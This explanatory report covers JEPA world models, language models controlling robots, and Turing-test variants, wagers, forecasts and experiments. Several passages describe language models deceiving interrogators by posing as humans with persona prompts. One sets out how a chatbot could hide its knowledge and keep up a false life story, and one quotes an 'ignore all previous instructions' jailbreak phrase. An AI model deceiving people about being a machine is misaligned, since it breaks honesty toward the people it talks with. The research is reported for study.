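Because the loss compares vectors and not pixels, the network doesn't have to predict how every leaf on a tree will move. It can leave those details out of its vectors. But it could also leave out everything else, because if both encoders produced the same vector for every input, the prediction would always be right and the loss would be zero. Developers have to prevent this, for example by forcing the vectors for different inputs to spread out.

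Meta's V-JEPA 2 has 1.2 billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of video and a million images, according to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). Meta then trained it on about 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how actions change a scene. To control a robot arm, a planning program proposes possible movements, the model predicts the result of each, and the program picks the one that should bring the arm closest to its goal. In two laboratories that were new to it, the system completed 65% to 80% of tasks that involved picking up and putting down unfamiliar objects.

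That is an impressive result from 62 hours of robot data. But a million hours of video is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and a four-year-old can do far more than pick things up and put them down. The model was small and learned only from recordings, while a child can push things over to see what happens. Even so, the amount of visual data clearly doesn't explain what children learn on its own.

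Newer JEPAs plan better. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a JEPA that learns to predict and act at the same time. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of object contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with many steps. Another system from October 2026, H-JEPA, stacks several predictors. The top one predicts furthest ahead, and its predictions become intermediate goals for the one below.

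Video generators, which predict pixels, have also shown unexpected abilities. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and read the answer from the video it produced. It could outline objects and solve simple mazes, although nobody had trained it for those tasks. Similarly, GPT-3 could translate or do sums after learning only to continue text. Veo still relies on language, though, because it takes its instructions in words.

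LeCun left Meta to pursue this approach at his own company, AMI Labs. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat says it is still doing research and has given no timetable for products, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. No system that started from video has come close to language models at mathematics, programming or conversation.

### Language models that control robots

If LeCun is right, language models should be especially bad at physical tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested nine models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only its notes and code. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room. The models controlled the robot by writing programs, while a separate controller kept it balanced, as Laurente-Ticong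 explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing the packages in the way. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got only five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. When a model lifted a box onto a shelf, it always pressed the box between the robot's palms and never closed the fingers around it.

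Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes the same weakness in an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 42 simulated tasks. The model did very well when the difficulty was intellectual, as in arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot models were better at precise movements but worse at understanding varied instructions.

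Much of this ability seems to come from programming, which language models learn from text. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compared 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their scores on coding tests and their ratings for controlling robots. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every model designed for robots. However, Astra 6.2 is rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which makes its odds of beating a given rival about nine times the predicted odds. Playground believes that developers have started training their models specifically to use robots. If so, text prediction gave the models a good starting point, and practice with robots is now adding ability that they did not get from text.

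These models are also slow and expensive. On real robots, the best one fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks that Playground tracks, and each completed task takes 30 minutes and costs $115. The software between the model and the robot causes some of these problems. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra had to stand three bottles upright with a pair of real robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls, taking a median of 16.6 minutes. With tools that let it send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes.

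In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, a language model interprets instructions and camera images and plans the work, and a second model turns the plan into arm and hand movements. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid took metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the right order for each car. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). That rate is still too low for many factories. If each bracket had an independent 96% chance of being right, and the robot corrected nothing, only about two-thirds of trays with ten brackets would be entirely right.

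Text contributed a great deal to the system. The first Gemini Robotics model was based on Gemini 2.0, according to Parada's *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (2025). A newer language model, Gemini 4 Argon, helped train version 2.5 by turning camera recordings of real scenes into thousands of simulated practice runs. But the training also used demonstrations on real robots and 5,000 hours of touch data, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

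Controlling robotic hands remains difficult. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous version, using five-fingered hands, could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time. Google says version 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the task. Even a 100% increase would raise the success rate for screwing in a bulb to only 72%.

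### What the extra input is good for

A typed Turing test doesn't require pictures, sound or other non-text input. Meta's Llama 3.1, which learned only from text, has done about as well as human witnesses in five-minute games. Pictures and sound could help in a much longer test, because a machine with some experience of a scene might need far less text to answer an expert's questions about it.

Images help with general intellectual work mainly by giving a system information that would be tedious or impossible to put into words, such as the contents of an architect's drawing, a brain scan or a computer screen. A system that can take in images is more general in the sense that it can do more kinds of work. It won't necessarily write better proofs or legal arguments, and the experiments with mixed data give little reason to expect that it will.

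LeCun's case is strongest for physical skill. People rarely describe how they move their fingers, and a description would be little use to a robot with different hands. But it isn't obvious which kind of data is missing. The company Physical Intelligence taught robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras and more demonstrations, recorded while people operated the robots by remote control. The roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* had expected both tasks to require a sense of force. In *Robots Still Suck*, ChinaTalk reports from a major robotics conference in November 2026 that general-purpose robots are still a long way off, and that roboticists disagree about how to build them.

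## Versions of the test used in prizes, wagers and forecasts

A five-minute chat with a student and a two-hour interview with an AI researcher can both be Turing tests, but the second is far harder to pass. Turing left most of the details open, so people who later offered prizes or made bets had to specify them to decide who won.

### What makes a test easy or hard

In the simplest version, an interrogator questions a single witness and decides whether it is human. The result depends on how suspicious the interrogators are, so researchers also need to know how often interrogators accept real people. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites an experiment in which interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. The first figure alone would look like a pass. A three-party test avoids this problem, because a suspicious interrogator can't reject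 both witnesses.

More time helps interrogators who read the evidence correctly. Suppose five minutes of chat gives them 0.5 nats of evidence on average, enough to move even odds to about 1.6 to 1. Two hours at the same rate gives 12 nats, or odds of about 160,000 to 1. But interrogators who mistake signs of a machine for signs of a person grow more confident in the wrong answer. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen extended their games from 5 to 15 minutes, and interrogators still picked the better machines as the human more often than they picked the actual humans, as Dolan reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026).

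According to *Identity from the Outside*, interrogators detect machines better if they have played before or know language models well. In some experiments, people who could only read transcripts did worse than chance, so much of an expert's advantage probably comes from choosing the questions. A shared background may help too. In Jones and Bergen's games, students did slightly better than people recruited online, perhaps because they could ask each other about life on campus, as UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests.

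The human witness also affects the result. A witness who gives short, bored answers makes it easier for the machine to pass, while one who knows what machines are bad at can deliberately do those things. Organisers can encourage witnesses to make this effort by paying them only if the interrogator identifies them correctly. They can also let the players send pictures and recordings, which gives the interrogator more kinds of evidence and the machine more to get right.

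### Why "no better than chance" is a risky pass mark

Researchers often count a machine as passing if interrogators identify it no more often than they would by guessing. But if interrogators do just guess, every machine passes, including the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA in their experiments. Interrogators picked it as the human in only 23% of the five-minute games and 17% of the longer ones, so they could identify at least a weak machine.

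Even capable interrogators can appear to be guessing if there are too few games. Suppose they are right 70% of the time. In ten games, they would need at least nine correct answers for a standard statistical test to distinguish them from guessers, and they would get that many only 15% of the time. The machine would pass the other 85% of experiments, even though interrogators can usually identify it.

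*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish experiment, ran 36 games and let judges answer "undecided". The score was the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of games. With 17 correct final verdicts, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, the score was 0.03. This was not significantly different from zero, so the model met the preregistered criterion. But the margin of error was about 0.33 either way, so judges who are right 60% of the time and wrong 30% of the time could easily have produced the same result. A stricter rule would require the whole range within the margin of error to be close to zero, which would take many more games.

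### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, created the first regular contest based on the test. It ran every year from 1991. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who was a referee at the first contest, writes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the organisers wanted to give the programs "a fighting chance". The organisers limited each conversation to one topic and told the judges to talk naturally and avoid trick questions. The winning program fooled half the judges. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", which made almost any odd reply acceptable. From 1995 the judges could ask about anything.

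Each year's most human-like program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, whether or not it fooled anyone. According to the International Herald Tribune (2001), a program that fooled half the judges in text would win a silver medal and $25,000. The gold medal and $100,000 required a program that also looked and sounded like a person, but nobody ever won silver or gold.

The programs in the 2011 contest were far from winning silver. University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) lists the 20 questions used to choose the finalists, including "Which is larger, an ant or an anteater?" and "What letter comes after T?" Four programs reached the final, where four judges each questioned every program alongside a human. The judges identified the machine every time. Four schoolchildren in a junior contest also identified it every time, with only ten minutes per program.

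By 2018 each round lasted 25 minutes, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4. The post points out that even a perfect program would sometimes miss the silver medal by bad luck. If each of four judges had to guess, the program would have a 69% chance of fooling at least two of them. A program that fooled each judge only 30% of the time would still have a 35% chance of winning.

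The contest dropped this format in 2019, when members of the public chatted with 17 programs, knowing that they were programs, and there were no human witnesses. That was the last contest, held just before language models became good enough to compete seriously. In March 2025, the forecasting website Metaculus closed its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) with the result "Ambiguous".

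### The Kurzweil-Kapor wager

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins, according to Long Bets' *By 2029 no computer* (2002). *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the detailed rules the two men agreed on.

A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member chooses three judges and three human witnesses, called foils. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews the machine and each foil by text message for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The foils and the machine may invent life stories, but the foils may not use a computer to enhance their intelligence.

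The machine has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must declare it human. Each judge also ranks the four witnesses from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils. For example, a machine ranked 2, 3 and 4 has a median of 3, so it meets the second condition if the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1.

Three judges are too few to give a reliable result. If each is fooled with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are fooled is

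3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.3, this is 0.189 + 0.027, or about 22%. The rules also call for at least three trials, each with its own set of interviews, but don't specify how to combine the results. The table covers only the first condition.

| Chance of fooling each judge | Two or more judges fooled in one trial | In at least one of three trials | In at least two of three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
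| 10% | 3% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 22% | 52% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 99% | 88% |

If one good trial is enough, a machine that most judges correctly identify has an even chance of winning Kurzweil the bet. If the same trick works on all three judges, their mistakes aren't independent and their verdicts provide even less information. The ranking condition makes an undeserved pass less likely, but a perfect machine can also fail it. Four equally convincing witnesses can't all finish in the top half, so a perfect machine would meet this condition only somewhat more than half the time, even with ties counting in its favour.

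The rules also do not require the judges to know anything about AI. The committee could choose a novelist or someone who tests language models for a living, and their two-hour sessions would be very different tests.

### Turing tests in forecasting questions

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) is stricter about the people involved. All the judges and human witnesses must be experts on current AI systems and how they fail. The judges try their best to identify the machine, and the human witnesses do their best to prove that they are human. The conversations must last at least two hours.

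The pass mark, however, is low. At least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, those judges only have to rate it above one of them. The machine can therefore pass even if the other half correctly pick it out of the six witnesses, though only one in six judges would do so by guessing. With a single human witness, at least half the judges must rate the machine as more human than that person, which is much closer to Turing's criterion.

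Metaculus also includes a Turing test among the four conditions in its question about the first general AI system. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, reproduces the conditions in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A single system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files. It must also assemble a model Ferrari from instructions, average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. A separate question on "weakly general" AI requires a test equivalent to the Loebner silver medal.

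| Version | Judges | Length | Medium | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner silver medal, 2018 | Four | 25 minutes with a machine and a human | Text | Fool half the judges |
| Kurzweil-Kapor wager | Three, chosen by a committee | Two hours with each witness | Text | Fool two judges and rank level with or above two of three humans |
| Metaculus long test | AI experts | At least two hours | Any that allows language | Half the judges rate it above at least 20% of the humans |
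| Metaculus general AI | Told to ask difficult questions | Two hours | Text, images and audio | "Reliably pass" |

When a forecasting question about "general AI" includes a Turing test, the test can decide the date even if a system can already do everything else. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of predictions by a forecasting group, calls this an odd choice. Judges might still be able to identify a machine long after it had transformed the economy. A machine that passed might have little economic effect, for instance because it cost more than the people it could replace.

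### Tests with a voice or a body

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that words in a machine need some connection to experience of the world, and that a machine without that connection could not pass an unrestricted test. He proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a robot must be indistinguishable from a person in everything it does, including how it handles objects and moves among people. Loebner had a similar reason for requiring sight and sound for the gold medal.

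A judge in an embodied test could throw the witness a ball or hand over a tangled necklace. Assembling the model Ferrari in the Metaculus question is a much easier test, because the robot has to complete the model but doesn't have to move like a person. Even so, the humanoid robots that could not load a dishwasher in late 2026 would probably struggle with the model's small parts.

A telephone test falls between a typed test and one that requires a full robot body. *Human or Machine?* (Li, 2026) describes a telephone test for systems that take in and produce speech. These systems need natural timing and intonation as well as the right words. Li also tried using existing AI models as judges and found them unreliable, so organisers can't yet save money by replacing human judges with AI.

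### What forecasters expected

In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of 4 December 2028 for the long test. By October 2025 the median had moved to 10 May 2029, with a quarter of the probability before 9 November 2026 and another quarter after October 2033. The November 2026 date has now passed without a known success. Removing the quarter before that date and changing nothing else would move the median to between May 2029 and October 2033. This ignores how much the models improved in 2026, which could justify an earlier date.

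Forecasts favoured Kurzweil to win the wager, but by different margins. In October 2025, 525 forecasters gave him an 85% chance on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), written by one of the researchers behind the Direct Approach. A month later, his chance was only 52% on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. The gap may partly reflect different expectations about whether either man will concede before the final test, as both are allowed to do.

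Traders in another market, Manifold's *AGI When?*, bet on when a machine capable of passing a high-quality adversarial test will exist. The expected year was 2034 in May 2025 and 2046 in May 2026. This figure is an average, and the last option, 2049, also covers all later years. If traders thought the answer was either 2030 or 2049, an average of 2046 would mean an 84% chance of 2049. Machines did not become worse at conversation during that year. One explanation suggested by traders' comments is that nobody had planned a proper test and nobody would train a machine to lie well enough to pass one.

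The questions that combine the test with other abilities also had median forecasts that were years away. In October 2025, the median for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 17 October 2027. In March 2026, the median for the question about full general AI was September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

Only one market, Manifold's *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test*, directly addresses whether a text-based system will be the first to pass. In November 2025 it put the chance that the system will "primarily use text" at 65%, but only five people had traded in it. The definition depends on how the system thinks, not how it was trained. The system must take at least a million computing steps in sequence before it answers, and its thoughts must pass through readable words at least once every 100,000 steps. GPT-3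 takes about 400 steps per token, so 10,000 tokens of written reasoning would qualify.

A system that first learned to predict text, then learned to reason in long chains of vectors without writing anything down, would therefore count as language-model-based but not as primarily using text. A system trained on video from the start could count as primarily using text if it reasoned in words. The 65% is a weak forecast even for its own question, and it is little evidence of whether text prediction will have been the starting point.

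### Why nobody seems to have run the long test

As of December 2026, no one has published a report of a two-hour adversarial test with expert judges on a current language model. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games are the closest recent experiment, but their judges were members of the public. Dolan lists tests with computer science experts as a possible direction for future research.

Cost explains some of this. One trial under the wager's rules takes 24 hours of the judges' time and 18 hours of the foils', so three trials take 126 hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that comes to about $25,000, which is more than the stake. Whoever calls for a session before the final one in 2029 has to raise the money, so neither man has much reason to call one early. A better experiment would not cost much more. About 40 three-party games would usually distinguish a machine that fools judges 30% of the time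 from one that fools them half the time. If each game took two hours and involved one judge and one human witness, the 40 games would take 160 hours of their time and cost about $32,000. A large AI company could easily afford that, though a university might hesitate.

The companies have little reason to pay, however, because they sell assistants, and a certificate that their product can deceive experts for two hours would be poor advertising. Researchers have mostly stopped using the test, and CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes it as largely abandoned as a formal benchmark years ago.

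Developers also train chatbots to be open about being machines, which is a handicap when a judge asks whether they are human. In the short tests, a persona prompt was enough to make commercial models pose as people, but keeping up the pose for two hours is harder. The machine would need a consistent life story, believable gaps in its knowledge and a human typing speed, and a single polite refusal could give it away. Developers could train a chatbot to do all this, but few customers other than fraudsters would want one.

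Without an agreed test, anyone can announce a pass. Kurzweil rejected the claim for Eugene Goostman in 2014 and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?*

### Would an odd question unmask a current model?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1985 that only an unrestricted test, in which the judge can ask anything one could ask a person, has any theoretical interest. Some critics of the recent results think such a test would quickly expose language models. They often cite ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that a judge could use, in which the solver works out a rule from a few grids of coloured squares and applies it to a new grid. The judge could send the grids as pictures or type them out as letters.

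This objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now. The best language models can already use an abacus and arrange number tiles when they control simulated robots. Those tasks are not ARC puzzles, but they mean we can't safely assume that a model will fail at anything visual. The puzzles are also awkward for people, because a 30 by 30 grid has 900 squares, and a human witness who typed one every two seconds would need half an hour to answer. A machine that replied perfectly in ten seconds would lose the game because no person could do the same.

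Steve Worswick, whose program Mitsuku won the bronze medal five times, noticed the same problem with ordinary facts. Most people would say they had no idea what the population of Norway is, so a program that gave the exact figure would seem less human. A current model has to hide far more knowledge than Mitsuku had, and do so consistently. If it says it doesn't know Norway's population, the judge can ask a question an hour later that only someone who knew the figure would answer well.

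Judges would probably do better with invented tasks than with visual puzzles, because Lepori and colleagues found in early 2026 that models had trouble with new patterns. A judge could make up the rules of a small card game, play a few rounds, then change one rule and keep playing. Newer models may be better at this. But the judge in an adversarial test has two hours to look for a weakness and needs to find only one, whereas a fixed benchmark uses the same questions for every model.

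## Which systems have passed, and in what order

Nobody has published a long test with expert judges, so the record consists of shorter and easier ones. It begins in the early 1970s, when chatbots ran on hand-written rules.

### Programs without a language model

ELIZA is older, but PARRY was the first chatbot to take part in anything like a Turing test, as Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues recount in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025). The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote it to imitate a patient with paranoia. In 1972, doctors read transcripts and found it difficult to tell whether the patient was a person or a program. But they couldn't ask their own questions. A paranoid patient might also well dodge a question or abruptly change the subject, so when PARRY failed to understand something, its answer could pass for a symptom.

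Cleverbot, written by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, stored what its users typed and answered each remark with something a person had once said at a similar point in a conversation. At a festival in Guwahati, India, in 2011, volunteers held four-minute typed chats in front of an audience, which voted on whether each hidden partner was human. Voters judged Cleverbot to be human 59% of the time and the real people 63% of the time. Cleverbot came closer than any other early program to learning from text, although it reused whole lines and did not compute probabilities for new ones. Its score is hard to interpret because most of the voters were spectators, who did not choose the questions.

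The University of Reading announced in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, because it had convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human and the organisers took the 30% in Turing's forecast as the pass mark. Turing's criterion requires measuring how often a human imitator would succeed, which nobody had done. With so few judges, the program's true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 51%.

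### One witness at a time

The first results for language models came in 2023 from *Human or Not?*, an online game of two-minute chats. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month. The game's designers gave the bots life stories, slang and deliberate mistakes, and some bots left mid-chat. Players correctly identified their partner in 68% of all chats but in only 60% of chats with a bot, so the bots were taken for human 40% of the time.

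Jones and Bergen began their own tests that autumn, with five minutes per game and one witness. They tried eight versions of GPT-4 with different prompts and settings. The best convinced interrogators it was human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for human witnesses, according to Wellyanto and colleagues. ELIZA did better than three of the GPT-4 versions and all four versions of GPT-3.5.

Jones and Bergen published their second round in May 2024. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people, 50% for GPT-3.5 and 22% for ELIZA. Jones and Bergen claimed that GPT-4 had passed because interrogators did no better than chance at recognising it as a machine. The newer GPT-4o later reached 77% in a similar test.

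### Early failures against a human rival

Language models did far worse when a human witness competed with them. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, first had people read finished conversations and label each speaker. The readers recognised the machines only 47% of the time. In a later version, the researchers added a live game on a phone app, in which a judge put up to 20 questions to a person and to GPT-3.5. The judges identified GPT-3.5 every time. They could choose the subject, and they often asked about age and family, topics on which GPT-3.5 was poor at sounding like someone with feelings.

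Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely than anyone had before. They recruited interrogators with no expertise in AI, put the players in separate rooms and set no time limit. The interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, which lasted 14 minutes on average.

The study also included Turing's original game, in which a man poses as a woman, because Turing's criterion compares how often the machine and the man fool interrogators. Interrogators were right in 16 of those 37 games, or 43%, so the men fooled them 57% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo fooled them 3% of the time, so it clearly failed by Turing's standard.

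However, the result depends on one model and one prompt. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally, use no more than two sentences, seldom end with a question, make frequent grammatical errors, and deny being a robot in a single sentence. Formal prose full of mistakes is an odd way for a student to chat, and the instructions that worked in later tests were nearly the opposite. Temtsin and colleagues are suspicious of those friendlier instructions, noting that the slangy, careless young person GPT-4 played in the 2024 test resembled Eugene Goostman.

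### GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1

The first three-party passes came in March 2025, when Jones and Bergen posted their results online. The full version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in the journal PNAS in May 2026. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each participant played four games as interrogator and four as witness.

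The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Messages could have at most 300 characters. A program delayed each of the machine's replies according to its length, so that instant answers wouldn't reveal which chat was with the machine. A typical conversation had only eight messages.

Every language model received a basic prompt explaining that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. This prompt also contained recent news and details that a participant would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. In some games, GPT-4.5 and the largest version of Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) also received a persona prompt, with instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

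The table gives the win rates, meaning how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
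| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

GPT-4.5 won 185 of its 254 games with the persona (73%), a result that guessing would almost never produce. Llama 3.1's pass is less certain, because it won 49 of 108 games against students (45%), with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Students may therefore have been slightly better than chance at spotting it.

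Jones and Bergen then extended the games to 15 minutes and recruited 205 new participants from Prolific. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Over 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 3.1 won 56%. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was barely statistically significant.

Llama 3.1's overall figure is 56% at both lengths, but this partly hides the effect of time. The 15-minute players all came from Prolific, and Prolific players had picked Llama 3.1 as the human in 65% of the five-minute games. The fall to 56% could be chance. Interrogators did identify Llama 3.1 as the AI more often in five-minute games that went on longer, but in the 15-minute games, those who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. So it is unclear whether Llama 3.1's figure would keep falling in an hour-long game.

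### What the interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, asking about the witness's job or day. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, such as Turing's sum and chess problem.

The least effective approaches included asking about the weather and human experiences. This is unsurprising for a system trained on text, because people have written a lot about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override the developer's prompt. Few people tried either approach, and those who did may just have been better interrogators.

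Interrogators most often based their verdicts on how the witness wrote (27% of reasons) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Some of the most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a witness didn't know something any AI would know, which usually meant the witness was a person. Interrogators who picked ELIZA as the human often did so because, compared with modern chatbots, it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

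Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made a measurable difference to accuracy. Students were more accurate than Prolific players with almost every kind of question. They were more likely to ask about logic and mathematics, while Prolific players more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo.

### Why the models need a persona

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and Llama 3.1's from 38% to 56%. The basic prompt had already told both models to pass as human, so permission to deceive can't alone explain the improvement.

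A more likely explanation is post-training, which rewards complete sentences, patient explanations and offers of further help. A model told only to seem human still tends to write like an assistant, and interrogators have learned to recognise that style. A persona prompt describes someone who sends short messages and doesn't care much about the conversation, and the model was trained on millions of messages by such people.

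Experiments with speech provide some evidence for this. Li found in trial runs that voice systems often said they were intelligent assistants and waited for requests, even when the speaker wanted an ordinary chat. One remedy was to give the system a role, such as the speaker's mother asking about exam results. Zhang and colleagues found that BlenderBot, an older and much weaker chatbot that Meta had trained on conversations between people, was slightly harder to recognise from transcripts than ChatGPT. None of these experiments tested the idea directly by comparing a base model with its own post-trained version, using the same interrogators.

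Human expectations are part of the explanation, because AI judges react differently. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) describes an experiment at a Paris university in which seven language models from around spring 2025 each asked a hidden partner up to ten questions. They identified only 3 of 49 machines with minimal instructions and none with a detailed persona. The persona made the machines' answers about as long as people's (39 words against 38), but it could hardly improve on the 94% success rate of machines with minimal instructions. The judges called nearly every partner human, but they mistook 17 of 140 real people for machines, so they called people human slightly less often than machines.

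Jones and Bergen argue that a pass still counts if someone had to write the persona. Every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and ELIZA consisted of nothing else. A language model with no prompt would lose simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into the model instead of prompting it. To pass, the machine also has to seem more human than a real person, which takes more than avoiding obvious mistakes.

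The first three points are convincing if the question is whether the whole system passed, including its prompt. But the prompt's writers deserve some of the credit, since Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts on seven models. They tested the chosen combinations in new games, so this selection doesn't inflate the win rates. Their last point is weaker, because the human witnesses had no such coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

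By May 2026 a model could work out for itself what would seem human, which the models of early 2025 couldn't do. In the Finnish experiment described in *Cultural Competence in Context*, the researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own role prompt. They added only one instruction, to make each answer about as long as the human witness's. This helped the model, because length is one of the easiest ways to recognise a chatbot.

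### What Llama 3.1's pass says about learning from text

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens of text, with no images or audio. It then trained the model further on example dialogues and people's preferences between written replies. Meta also experimented with adapters for images, video and speech, but the released model takes in and produces only text.

One such model is enough to prove that a machine can pass a 15-minute typed test against ordinary people without ever receiving an image or a sound. This agrees with Mahoney's argument that a learner can acquire through words anything a judge can test through words. The model still had indirect contact with the physical world, because the people who wrote its training text could see, hear and touch things.

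Inputs other than text might still help. GPT-4.5, which accepts images, did much better than Llama 3.1, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to images. GPT-4o learned from text, images and sound, yet with the basic prompt it did no better than ELIZA. With a persona, it had reached 77% in games where it was the only witness. In these short games, the instructions evidently mattered far more than the kinds of data a model had learned from.

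Text-trained models seem weaker when the judges share an unusual physical experience. *Cultural Competence in Context* cites an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers can apparently tell a real climber's account of fear from an imitation that would fool most people. In the Finnish test, however, judges who relied on the witness's surroundings or bodily experience were right as often as they were wrong, though this happened in only 14 of 178 assessments.

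### More time, other languages and group chats

ChatGPT 5.2 met the criterion for a pass in the Finnish study, although 36 games were too few to rule out a real difference. The researchers had expected it to fail because Finnish makes up a small part of most training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. Even the grown children of Somali immigrants had found it hard to pass for majority Finns in an earlier game of the same type.

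The judges' confidence in their own language misled them. In the 58 assessments where they relied mainly on wording, slang, grammar or typing errors, they were wrong much more often than right. When one judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves, one witness answered in standard Finnish and recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. The other used colloquial forms and left out a comma, which the judge took as a sign of a human. Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life or for the known habits and limits of language models.

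If length matters because it gives the judge more evidence, the number of questions is a better measure than the number of minutes. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but everyone played judge and witness at the same time, and judges asked only about five questions each. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute test probably asked about twice as many, since a typical conversation had 22 messages.

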